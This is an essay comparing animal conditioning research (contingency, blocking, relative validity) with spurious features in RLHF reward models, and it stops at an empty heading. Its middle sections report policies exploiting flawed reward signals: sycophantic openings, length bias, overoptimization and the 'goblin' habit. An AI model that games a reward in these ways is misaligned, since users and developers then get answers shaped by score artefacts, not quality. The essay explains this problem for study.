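# Contingency, blocking and cue competition as limits on spurious associations in animals and reward models

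## Pairing, prediction and spurious cues

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to respond to one event because it signals another. A dog that hears the same sound before every meal starts to salivate at the sound. Experiments from the late 1960s onwards showed that animals learn about a signal when it changes the odds of what follows, and learn little about a signal that arrives alongside one they already rely on. These findings contradicted the view, held by psychologists for decades, that pairing the two events fully explains the learning. The limits spare animals many spurious associations, which are learned links to things that merely happened to be present when something important occurred. People who train language models have a similar problem. They fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to records of which of two answers somebody preferred, and the network can learn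 to reward a property that only tends to accompany good answers, such as length.

Ivan Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) describes the best-known demonstration, from his laboratory in Petrograd. The experimenters first performed a small operation to move the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek, where they could measure the flow. On several occasions they started a metronome and at once gave the dog food. When they later started the metronome without giving food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops within 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. The metronome is the cue, or conditioned stimulus (CS), and the food is the outcome, or unconditioned stimulus (US). Even the sight of food is a learned cue. Pavlov's colleague Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not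 salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

### Measuring fear with a lever

The experiments that overturned the pairing view mostly measured fear instead of salivation. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper by the psychologist Leon Kamin for a 1967 symposium, describes the procedure, which Estes and Skinner had described in 1941. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, which become available at irregular intervals averaging two and a half minutes. After five two-hour sessions, each rat presses at a steady rate. Then, four times a session, a cue such as white noise or a light in an otherwise dark box comes on for three minutes, followed immediately by a half-second shock. The shock comes whatever the rat does, and pressing the lever still produces food. A rat that has learned to fear the cue presses less while it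 is on.

The suppression ratio turns this into a number:

suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

A rat that presses 40 times before the cue and 40 times during it has a ratio of 0.5, which means the cue has not changed its behavior. With 40 presses before and 10 during, the ratio is 0.2. A rat that stops pressing altogether during the cue has a ratio of 0, so a lower ratio means stronger fear. Kamin's rats came close to 0 after very few trials.

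The ratio measures interrupted pressing, which Kamin treats as an index of the association, much as Pavlov treated saliva. The index is imperfect because a light disturbs pressing slightly the first time it comes on, before any shock has followed it. A ratio of 0.45 therefore need not mean that a rat has learned anything, and the evidence comes mainly from comparisons between groups. In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin puts the total at more than 1,000 rats in more than 100 groups. The learned reaction also differs from the reaction to shock. Rescorla points out in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988) that shock makes a rat abruptly more active, while a tone that signals shock makes it far less active.

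### Why pairing alone would credit every bystander

A cue and an outcome are contiguous when they occur close together in time, regardless of what happens when the cue is absent. Pavlov called coincidence in time the "first and most essential requisite" for a new conditioned reflex, but he also required the animal to be alert and healthy and the cue to start before the outcome. One dog was given the smell of vanillin 427 times just after acid entered its mouth and learned nothing about the smell, whereas a different smell that came before the acid worked after 20 pairings. Pavlov held that the reflex would form without fail once an experimenter had met these conditions. In 1967 Kamin still described contiguity as the usual requirement for conditioning, and Rescorla found much the same account in textbooks published between 1966 and 1987.

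Pavlov's laboratory shows the problem with a rule that strengthens a link every time a cue coincides with food. He complained that footfalls, slamming doors, passing vans, street cries and even shadows on the wall disturbed the dogs and spoiled his measurements, so he had a special laboratory built with soundproof rooms and an isolating trench around it. A dog in an ordinary house isn't isolated in this way. Each of those sounds and shadows will coincide with a meal sooner or later, and a learner following this rule would eventually expect food from all of them.

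A learner that strengthens a link when the cue and outcome occur together, and weakens it when the cue occurs alone, can still form a spurious association. Suppose food arrives in 4 of every 10 minutes when a van is passing, and also in 4 of every 10 minutes when no van is passing. The learner will settle on an expectation of about 0.4 for the van, although the van makes no difference to the food. It doesn't compare this with how often food arrives in the van's absence. Psychologists call that comparison contingency, or ΔP, and calculate it as the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without it. Rescorla concluded that contiguity is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. He taught undergraduates to think of the conditioned animal as something like a scientist looking for a cause, and denied that it links events "willy-nilly".

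### Four kinds of spurious feature

In a reward model, the counterpart of a cue is a feature, which is a property of an answer, such as its length or flattering tone, that can raise or lower the score. A feature can mislead a learner in several ways that call for different remedies.

A *coincidental feature* sometimes accompanies an outcome, but the outcome is no more likely with the feature than without it. For example, a football fan wears red socks to some of the matches that the team wins, but the team wins just as often when the fan doesn't wear them. The socks may look lucky after five matches, but they will not after five hundred if the fan also keeps track of the matches without them.

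A *redundant feature* is correlated with the outcome but adds no information about it once the real cause is known. For example, pavements are wetter when umbrellas are out, but someone who knows whether it has rained learns nothing more about the pavement by counting umbrellas. Opening an umbrella on a dry day also does not make the pavement wet.

Sometimes the data never separate the redundant feature from the cause, and the redundant feature is then called an *inseparable feature*. Suppose a person who cannot digest milk has only ever had milk and coffee together, and every cup brings on a stomach ache. The milk is to blame, but the record fits the coffee equally well. More white coffee would not change that, but one black coffee would, because it would show what happens without the milk.

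*Rater bias* is a different problem because the feature does affect the outcome. For example, a teacher might give higher marks for neat handwriting, although the school wants marks to reflect content alone. A pupil who concludes that neatness raises marks is then correct.

A method that protects against one of these spurious cues may not protect against the others. Comparing matches with and without the socks can show that the socks make no difference, but a similar comparison can't rule out umbrellas as the cause of wet pavements, because pavements are wet more often on umbrella days. Letting umbrellas and rain compete as predictors can rule out umbrellas, provided it sometimes rains when nobody is out. Competition can't help in the coffee case, which has no comparable occasions to separate the cues. Learning better from the teacher's marks only makes the pupil more certain that handwriting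 matters.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry probability

To build a reward model, developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and records which is better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual reason for asking in this way: a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet can often say with confidence which of two is the more accurate or the safer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

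P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half, a margin of 1 gives about 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become more probable under the formula. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it, and a raw score such as 4.2 is not enough to judge whether an answer is good.

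The formula makes an assumption about raters that can be false. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training brings the model as close to the preference probabilities in the data as the Bradley-Terry form allows. The match is exact when that form holds and the network is flexible enough. The target is what raters chose, so it includes their biases. The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that raters compared, and elsewhere the scores are extrapolations.

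Each comparison also doesn't show which feature led the rater to prefer one answer. Zhao gives the example of a rater comparing two answers to a medical question. The chosen answer is cautious and admits uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the caution counted, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. Kamin similarly asked whether, when rats get a noise and a light together before a shock, each part of the compound gets credit, and how much.

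*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added the same sycophantic opening phrase to chosen answers with probability 0.8 and to rejected answers with probability 0.2, then trained reward models on the altered data. If the two draws are independent, only the chosen answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 4%. When just one answer has the phrase, it is therefore the chosen answer 16 times out of 17. A model that fitted these data perfectly would add ln 16, or about 2.8 points, to the score for the rest of the answer whenever an answer opened with the phrase. A model that was good at rejecting redundant features would still do this, because the phrase predicts the label even when the quality of both answers is known.

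Length is harder to classify. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites findings that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful, which would make length a redundant feature or a rater bias. But some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing the link between length and reward also lowered accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Nor do reward models always favour longer answers. On mathematical problems, the baseline reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning* scored them markedly lower.

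### Optimising a policy against the score

Developers use a reward model's score to change the language model that writes the answers, called the policy, so a small error in the score can do more harm than it would if the reward model only ranked answers in an archive. The simplest method is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to train on. The other common method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring answers more often. Reward models are now one of several sources of reward, since developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. They still matter for open-ended answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the last stage of the DeepSeek R1 recipe mixed automatically checked problems with preference reward models.

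Selecting answers by their reward model score magnifies small errors in the model. Suppose the model wrongly credits a feature found in one answer in ten, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers that would otherwise score equally. The kept answer will have the feature whenever at least one of the 16 does, so the feature's frequency rises from 10% to about 81%.

Reinforcement learning can do the same. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for the distance between the new policy and the original one, measured as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Zhao derives the optimal policy for this objective, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a feature wrongly adds 0.5 to the reward, an answer with it is preferred to an otherwise equal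 answer without it only 62% of the time. But optimizing the policy makes the answer with the feature about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other when β is 0.25, and about 55 times when β is 0.125. This fits a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

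In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model as its proxy, and optimised policies against the proxy. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), and then fell. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in the gold score.

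OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI does not say whether the signal came from a Bradley-Terry model, or whether creature words were a redundant companion of playful writing or something the signal favoured in their own right. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's own outputs then went back into its training data,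 which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

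## Contingency: whether the outcome is likelier with the cue than without it

To calculate ΔP, an experimenter divides the time into periods and records whether each contains the cue, the outcome, both or neither. Suppose a rat spends ten hours in a box, divided into 300 two-minute periods. A tone sounds throughout 60 of them, and the rat gets at least one shock in 24 of those 60. It also gets at least one shock in 24 of the 240 periods without the tone.

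| | Shock | No shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| No tone | 24 | 216 | 240 |

ΔP = P(shock | tone) − P(shock | no tone) = 24/60 − 24/240 = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

The vertical bar means "given". Only half of the periods with a shock have the tone, but shocks are still four times as likely with the tone as without it, because the tone is on for only a fifth of the time. If shocks came in 96 of the 240 periods without the tone, instead of 24, ΔP would fall to 0, even though the rat would experience tone and shock together as often as before. An experimenter can therefore change the contingency without changing the number of pairings, and test which of the two the animal's fear depends on.

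ΔP ranges from 1, when the outcome always occurs with the cue and never without it, to −1, when the outcome always occurs without the cue and never with it. Its value also depends on which event is used to predict the other. If the rat's shocks were used to predict the tone, the same table would give 24/48 − 36/252, or about 0.36. Murphy (1999), in *Relative contingency learning in Pavlovian conditioning*, prefers ΔP to the chi-square statistic partly for this reason, since a cue comes before its outcome and chi-square is the same whichever event is the predictor.

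### Why an unpaired control is not neutral

A rat's reaction to a tone after training can depend on more than how the tone and the shocks were related. Repeated shocks can make the rat jumpy, and repeated tones can make it stop noticing them. Experimenters use a control group to allow for such effects. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, examined six conventional controls and rejected them all. For example, a group that hears only tones has no experience of shock, and a group that gets only shocks hears the tone for the first time in the test.

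The most popular alternative was the "explicitly unpaired" control, in which animals receive cues and outcomes in the same session but never close together. Rescorla objected that this replaces a positive contingency with a negative one. If shocks never come near the tone, the tone signals a period of safety. If shocks occurred outside the tone as often as in the table above but never during it, ΔP would be 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. A difference between the groups might then reflect fear of the tone in the paired group, relief at the tone in the unpaired group, or both. The same objection applies to a control in which the shock always comes just before the tone, and to a comparison with a second cue that shock never follows.

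Rescorla and LoLordo showed in 1965 that animals learn about safety. They trained dogs on a Sidman avoidance task, in which shocks arrive without warning unless the dog makes a response that postpones the next one. Frightened dogs respond faster, so the response rate measures fear. The experimenters then confined the dogs and played tones to two groups. One group also received shocks, but never paired with the tones. When the tones later sounded during the avoidance task, the response rate hardly changed in the group that had heard only tones, but fell substantially in the group that had also received shocks. Neither group had experienced a tone paired with a shock, so a theory that counts only pairings cannot explain the difference.

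Rescorla proposed a "truly random" control instead. The experimenter uses two independent random timers, one for the cue and one for the outcome, and lets some pairings happen by chance. The cue must give no information about outcomes at any later point in the session, so the control would fail if the cue reliably preceded a shock by 30 minutes. The control animals get the same cues and outcomes as the experimental ones, so the experimenter doesn't need to list in advance every other effect those events might have.

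One objection to the random control was that its chance pairings would themselves produce conditioning. Rescorla replied that this assumes pairing is sufficient for conditioning, which was the point in dispute. He added that someone studying how animals learn that a cue means safety could object, by the same logic, that the random control presents the cue without shock too often. The proper control would then be to pair the cue with shock every time, which Rescorla thought absurd. He accepted a different objection, that a sequence which is random for the experimenter may not be random for the animal, but pointed out that it applies equally to unpaired controls.

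Rescorla (1966), in *Predictability and number of pairings in Pavlovian fear conditioning*, had already used the random procedure with dogs trained on the avoidance task. One group received cues and shocks at random. A second group had the same schedule but received only the shocks that fell in the 30 seconds after a cue began. A third group received shocks only when the cue was absent. During the later test, the cue made the second group respond faster and the third group respond more slowly. It had no effect on the random group, even though that group had experienced about as many pairings as the second.

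### Rescorla's 1968 experiments with rats

In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) repeated the comparison with 24 rats and added a group to control for the total number of shocks. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. Rescorla then removed the levers and gave the rats five two-hour sessions, each with 12 two-minute tones separated by an average of eight minutes. Eight rats, Group R-1, got 12 half-second shocks per session at random times. Group G had the same schedule, but without the shocks that would have fallen outside a tone. The tone was on for a fifth of the time, so this left an average of 2.4 shocks per session. Group R-2 also got 2.4 shocks per session, but at random times.

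| Group | Average shocks during tones, all sessions | Average shocks at other times | Fear of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 12 | 0 | Strong |
| R-1 | 12 | 48 | Little or none |
| R-2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | Little or none |

Rescorla put the levers back, let the rats settle for two sessions and then held ten test sessions with four tones each and no shocks. At first, rats in Group G pressed far less during the tone than without it, but their fear faded over the ten sessions almost to the level of the other groups. The other two groups pressed at about the same rate with or without the tone. Group R-1 had as many pairings as Group G, and Group R-2 had as many shocks in total, so neither the number of pairings nor the number of shocks explains why only Group G feared the tone.

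Shocks had been equally likely throughout the tone, yet Group G's fear appeared strongest when the tone began and weakened as it continued. Rescorla suggested that the food schedule might explain this. The longer a rat has gone without pressing, the more likely its next press is to produce food, so the temptation to press grows even if the fear stays constant. Alternatively, the start of a tone may be easier to notice than its continuation.

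The second experiment tested intermediate contingencies in 80 rats, divided into ten groups of eight. For each group, Rescorla set the probability of shock per two-minute period with the tone and without it, and named the group after the two numbers. The table gives the expected number of periods with at least one shock under each schedule. The worked example uses the numbers for group .4-.1.

| Group | Tone periods with shock (of 60) | Other periods with shock (of 240) | ΔP |
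|---|---|---|---|
| .4-.4 | 24 | 96 | 0 |
| .4-.2 | 24 | 48 | 0.2 |
| .4-.1 | 24 | 24 | 0.3 |
| .4-0 | 24 | 0 | 0.4 |
| .2-.2 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| .2-.1 | 12 | 24 | 0.1 |
| .2-0 | 12 | 0 | 0.2 |
| .1-.1 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| .1-0 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four groups with a ΔP of 0 showed little or no fear of the tone and did not differ reliably from one another, although one had never been shocked and another had received shocks in 40% of all periods. Among groups with the same probability of shock during the tone, fear was weaker the more often shocks came without it, and every pairwise difference of this kind was statistically reliable on the first test day. Among groups with the same probability of shock outside the tone, fear was stronger the more often shocks came during it.

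The most informative comparison is between Group .1-0 and Group .4-.4. Rats in Group .4-.4 experienced the tone and shock together about four times as often, and received many more shocks overall, yet they were much less afraid of the tone. If fear grew with the number of pairings, they should have been more afraid. Subtracting something for each tone without a shock doesn't explain the result, because Group .1-0 had more of those tones, about 54 against 36. Of these differences, only the shocks that Group .4-.4 received outside the tone are consistent with Rescorla's result.

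The statistical support for this comparison is partly indirect. Rescorla reported individual tests only between groups with the same probability of shock during the tone, and between the four groups with a ΔP of 0. In these tests, .1-0 differed from .1-.1, and .1-.1 did not differ from .4-.4. Murphy complains that Rescorla also omitted some comparisons needed to separate contingency from the number of pairings and shocks, though the plotted results support the same conclusion.

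The effect of extra shocks is stronger evidence for contingency than the effect of shocks during the tone. Every group heard 60 tones, so raising the probability of shock during the tone also raised the number of pairings. In 1980, Gibbon and colleagues separated probability from the number of pairings, using pigeons that learned to peck at a lit key before grain arrived. When they added lit-key trials without grain and kept the number of pairings constant, the speed of learning and its final level depended on the number of pairings. The added trials lowered ΔP but did not weaken the response as a simple contingency account would predict. They did, however, make the birds take longer to stop pecking once the grain stopped altogether.

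Extra outcomes have much more consistent effects. In a 1973 experiment by Gamzu and Williams, described in Murphy's review, pigeons learned to peck at a lit key that signalled grain, but failed to learn when grain was as likely with the key dark. Durlach and Shane found a similar effect in rats that pushed open the flap of a food tray. Rats that press a lever for food also press less when they get free food. Experimenters now call this manipulation contingency degradation, and some record dopamine release during it.

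A cue can come to suppress a response even if the outcome sometimes or always follows it. Witcher and Ayres obtained this effect in 1980 with a cue that was sometimes followed by shock, although shock was more frequent without the cue. In an experiment by Cotton, Goodall and Mackintosh, the outcome always followed the cue but was smaller than at other times. Murphy reports that this cue also became inhibitory.

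### Competition with the surroundings

Rats in Group .4-.4 did learn about shock. Gallistel (2021) writes in *Robert Rescorla* that rats trained this way freeze as soon as someone puts them in the box at the start of a session. Similarly, Blanchard and Blanchard (1969) found that rats crouched in the box where they had received unsignalled shocks, and crouched less in a different one. The rats had learned to fear a particular place rather than just becoming nervous in general.

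This suggests an explanation that requires no calculation of probabilities. The box is itself a cue, present with or without the tone. Shocks between tones strengthen the rats' fear of the box, and if the box already predicts shock, the rats learn little about the tone. In the .1-0 group, the box on its own is safe, so the rats learn mainly about the tone. Rescorla had considered two other explanations in 1968. One was that shocks during the tone make it frightening, shocks outside it make it a safety signal, and the two effects happen to cancel out when the probabilities are equal. The other was that the extra shocks make the rat attend to things other than the tone, though he noted that this did not explain why some cues actively reduce fear.

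Signalling the extra shocks can test whether the box is responsible. If a light comes on just before every shock that falls outside the tone, the tone's two-by-two table does not change, and its ΔP is still 0. But the rat can now associate those shocks with the light, which makes the box less frightening and should let the rat learn more about the tone. In 1984 Rescorla reported that signalling the extra shocks did weaken their effect on fear of the main cue. Paula Durlach had found much the same a year earlier with pigeons and extra food. An animal that calculated ΔP from all periods would not show this improvement, but one that left out the periods with the light would. The result therefore does not rule out every kind of calculation, though competition between cues explains it more simply.

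Murphy obtained more direct evidence of competition in experiments with rats and food. A lever served as a "trial marker", so the rats could tell when a trial was happening even without the main cue. When the main cue raised the likelihood of food, the rats went to the food tray more often during it. When the cue made no difference, they instead pressed the lever, which had become a signal for food in the cue's place.

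Murphy reconciles the two accounts using a distinction drawn by the vision scientist David Marr. ΔP can describe what a learner achieves without describing how, much as a theory of efficient foraging can predict where a bird will feed even though the bird doesn't do the calculations. Under some conditions, Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 error-correcting rule ranks cues in the same order as ΔP.

### What counts as the absence of the cue

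The time without a tone has no natural unit, so ΔP depends on how that time is divided. Rescorla's figures use two-minute periods because the tones lasted two minutes. If every gap between tones lasted exactly eight minutes and each gap counted as one occasion, the chance of a gap without shock in Group .4-.4 would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The probability of shock without the tone would then be 0.87 and ΔP would be −0.47, even though shock was equally likely at any moment with or without the tone.

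Using equal periods for both conditions removes this distortion, but ΔP still depends on their length. Gallistel points out that as the periods get shorter, the number with a shock stays about the same while the number without one grows without limit. Both probabilities therefore approach 0, and so does the difference between them. For the same experience of the rats in Group .4-0, ΔP is 0.4 with two-minute periods but about 0.004 with one-second periods.

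Gallistel also objects to the word "probability" in Rescorla's description, because a two-minute tone could contain two or even three shocks. A value of 0.4 was the probability of at least one shock, and the average was about half a shock per tone. Gallistel recalls that Rescorla agreed when they discussed this years later. Gallistel prefers to compare rates, which in Group .4-0 were about 0.26 shocks per minute with the tone and none without it, and to use information theory to measure how much the tone reduces uncertainty about when the next shock will come. The objection is a serious problem for ΔP as an exact measure of learning. It matters less for Rescorla's comparisons, because with periods of equal length ΔP is 0 whenever the two rates are equal and positive whenever shocks come faster during the tone.

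### Random schedules and the order of events

A truly random schedule does not always leave a cue neutral. Murphy cites experiments by Quinsey and by Kremer, both from 1971, in which animals became afraid of a cue that was unrelated to shock. Benedict and Ayres found in 1972 that this was more likely when chance pairings came early, before the animals had experienced many cues and shocks separately.

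Early fear is reasonable on the evidence an animal has so far. If a shock accompanies each of the first two tones and none has yet come without a tone, the observed ΔP is 1. In a footnote to the 1967 paper, Rescorla acknowledged that a single pairing counts as a high contingency and that single pairings might matter more when there have been few events. But the order of events affected the animals even though it does not change ΔP for a complete session. Protection against coincidental cues therefore depends on whether the animal has enough later experience to correct a misleading start, and on how much weight it gives that experience.

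Animals may also learn more from a zero contingency than not to fear the cue. Baker and Mackintosh gave rats a tone and water at unrelated times, and later found it hard to teach them that the tone predicted either water or its absence. They concluded that the rats had learned that the two were unrelated. Other researchers dispute that interpretation, but if it is correct, a cue that has been irrelevant for a long time is harder to learn about when it becomes useful.

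When the contingency is zero, people make a different mistake and tend to see a connection if the outcome is common. In a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students chose on each trial whether to press a button, then judged how much control they had over a green light. Whether or not they pressed, the light came on in 25% of trials for some students and 75% for others. ΔP was 0 in both cases, but students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often. A student who pressed 20 times would see the light after about 5 presses in the 25% condition and about 15 in the 75% condition. Those coincidences are easy to mistake for control unless the student gives equal weight to the trials without a press. Rescorla's rats showed no comparable increase in fear between the .1-.1 and .4-.4 groups, but pressing a button and hearing a tone are different enough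 that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Relative validity: the same record, different learning

Allan Wagner, Frank Logan, Karl Haberlandt and Thomas Price published an experiment in 1968 that shows a more basic limit of ΔP. During training, the cue of interest, a light, always came with one of two tones, A or B. Each tone accompanied it equally often. For one group of animals, the outcome always followed the light with tone A and never followed the light with tone B. For the other group, the outcome followed each combination half the time.

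| | Outcome after light + tone A | Outcome after light + tone B | Outcome after the light overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones informative | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tones uninformative | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In both groups, the outcome followed the light half of the time and did not occur between trials, so the light's ΔP was 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Yet when tested with the light alone, the animals responded to it much less if the tones had been informative about the outcome. Psychologists call this the relative validity effect, because learning about a cue depends on how well it predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same result in rats, measured by how much a cue interrupts licking.

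For the group with informative tones, the light is redundant, since an animal that knows which tone is playing learns nothing more from the light. For the other group, the tones do not distinguish trials with the outcome from trials without it, so the light is as good a signal as either tone. Murphy extended the finding to food, showing that rats' response to a moderately predictive cue depended on whether they had also been trained with a perfect predictor. Relative contingency also had an effect in a further experiment, in which the other cue perfectly predicted that no food would come.

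Calculating ΔP separately for each cue can expose a coincidence but does not show how to divide credit between cues that arrive together. Comparing trials with and without the light while holding the tone constant might help, but this was impossible in Wagner's experiment because the tones never came without the light. The animals couldn't check whether the outcome would follow tone A alone, yet they still gave the light less credit when tone A was the better predictor.

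## Blocking and overshadowing: how cues trained together compete

In the relative validity experiment, the light and the tones appeared together from the first trial. Kamin instead let rats learn about one cue before adding another, which tests whether what a rat already expects limits what it learns next. In the main experiment, the rats first had 16 trials in which an 80-decibel (dB) noise came before a shock. For the next eight trials, a light came on with the noise, and the shock followed as before. Finally, the light came on alone, without a shock, while the rats pressed the lever for food. Comparison groups had only some of these trials, or all of them in a different order.

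| Before the compound trials | Trials with noise and light together | After the compound trials | Median suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | None | 0.05 |
| 16 with noise | 8 | None | 0.45 |
| None | 8 | 16 with noise | 0.25 |
| 24 with noise | None | None | 0.44 |

Rats that had only the compound trials almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that already feared the noise hardly reacted to the light, although they had received the same number of light-shock pairings. Their ratio of 0.45 was almost the same as that of rats that had never seen the light before. This weak learning about a cue added to one that is already known to predict the outcome is called blocking.

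Rats given the noise trials after the compound trials received as many shocks as the blocked rats, yet they feared the light significantly more. They feared it less than rats given only compound trials did, which Kamin attributed to the four days between their last compound trial and the test. When Kamin swapped the cues, a light that rats already feared blocked learning about the noise just as completely. Blocking also persisted when rats had 24 compound trials instead of eight, with a ratio to the light of 0.45.

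### From attention to surprise

Rats noticed a light when it was first added to a noise they already feared. This ruled out Kamin's initial idea that a rat absorbed by the noise might not notice the light, and he described the observation as "clearly fatal to our original theoretical notions". Across several experiments, 153 rats had 16 noise trials and then at least one compound trial, with the light added. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial, before the shock or its absence could have had any effect. A rat that usually presses 40 times in three minutes would go from about one press during the cue to about seven. The ratio rose in 106 rats, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 30.

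The rats could also use the light when it predicted something new. Kamin took rats that feared the noise and gave some of them the noise and light together without a shock. After one such trial their ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.02 in rats that heard the noise alone without a shock. After eight trials it had reached 0.41, but it dropped to 0.17 when the noise next came without the light. The rats had learned, at least partly, that the noise was safe only when the light came with it.

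A rat that shows no fear of a cue may still have learned a little about it, and may then need less training to become afraid. To check for this, Kamin ended one version of the experiment with four pairings of the light and shock. During these pairings, the median ratio was 0.28 in rats given the usual eight compound trials and 0.38 in rats that had never seen the light, so blocking was not quite total. The ratio was also 0.28 in a third group, which had one compound trial followed by seven trials with the noise alone. All the measurable learning about the light had therefore come from the first compound trial.

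Attention could still explain these results if rats notice the light once, find it redundant and ignore it from then on. Kamin accepted that the data fitted this idea, but changing the shock suggested another explanation. He trained rats on the noise with the normal shock of 1 milliamp (mA), then raised it to 4 mA when he added the light. The ratio to the light fell to 0.14, which shows that the rats had learned to fear it. Rats that received 4 mA throughout had a ratio of 0.36, not significantly different from the usual 0.45. The increase in shock had therefore restored learning, not the strength of the shock alone. Psychologists call this effect unblocking.

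A second, unexpected shock five seconds after the normal one also enabled rats to learn about the light. Rats that received the double shock from the start of training learned no faster than rats that received the single one, so the effect was not simply due to a more intense outcome. Kamin concluded that an outcome strengthens an association only if it surprises the animal. Surprise might make the rat scan its memory of what has just happened, and so connect the light with the shock. If the noise had already led the rat to expect the shock, the rat would not scan its memory. Kamin admitted that the extra shock might instead make the rat more alert on the next trial, and that the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Rescorla and Wagner later expressed the idea of surprise as an equation.

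Other results fit the idea that learning about the light depends on how strongly the rat expects the shock when the light first appears. After only four noise trials, blocking was partial and the ratio to the light was 0.26. When Kamin then played the noise 12 times without a shock before starting the compound trials, rats learned about the light almost normally. Playing the noise without a shock after the compound trials did not reveal any fear of the light, which bears on whether rats fail to learn about a blocked cue or learn about it without showing it. Among rats trained with a quieter, 50 dB noise, those that still pressed more during the early compound trials tended to fear the light more later, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the two ratios.

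The timing of the competing cue mattered too. Kamin trained rats to fear the noise, then paired a three-minute light with shock and added the noise for only the last five seconds. These rats learned about the light more slowly than rats that had the light alone, and at the same rate as rats whose light went off five seconds early. Noise during the first five seconds of the light had no effect, and neither did noise at the end if the rats had no previous training with it.

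Blocking can also make an animal miss a useful cue. In another experiment, noise and light together always came before a shock, but the noise alone never did, so only the light separated dangerous trials from safe ones. Rats without earlier training learned this within 16 trials, and their ratio to the light was 0.13. Rats that had first had 16 trials of noise followed by shock did not learn it at all in the same number. They behaved as if the noise had become a less reliable signal. This is hard to explain with a simple account based on surprise, since each noise without a shock should have made the next shock a little less expected. The protection against redundant cues depended on what the rats had learned first, even after the noise alone had stopped predicting shock.

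### What counts as a surprising change

If any surprise restores learning, a different outcome of the same strength should do so. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (1997) tested this in *Unblocking with Qualitative Change of Unconditioned Stimulus*, using foot shock and a 30-second swim in ice water. Earlier work had found that the two suppressed lever pressing equally. Rats had 15 pairings of a sound with shock, then one trial in which a flashing light accompanied the sound. When shock followed that trial too, the rats feared the light less than controls did. When the swim followed instead, their fear of the light did not differ significantly from that of controls.

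The difference between blocked rats that got the shock and those that got the swim fell just short of significance, and changing the outcome has not always worked in other laboratories. Blaisdell and colleagues cite failures by Ganesan and Pearce, who switched between food and water, and by Williams, who switched between sucrose and ordinary food pellets. Bakal, Johnson and Rescorla restored learning by changing a loud klaxon to a shock, but not by changing a shock to a klaxon, and suspected that the shock was more unpleasant. A stronger outcome therefore removes blocking more dependably than one that is merely different. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because some experimenters have also weakened blocking by giving fewer outcomes per trial than the animal expected.

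### Overshadowing

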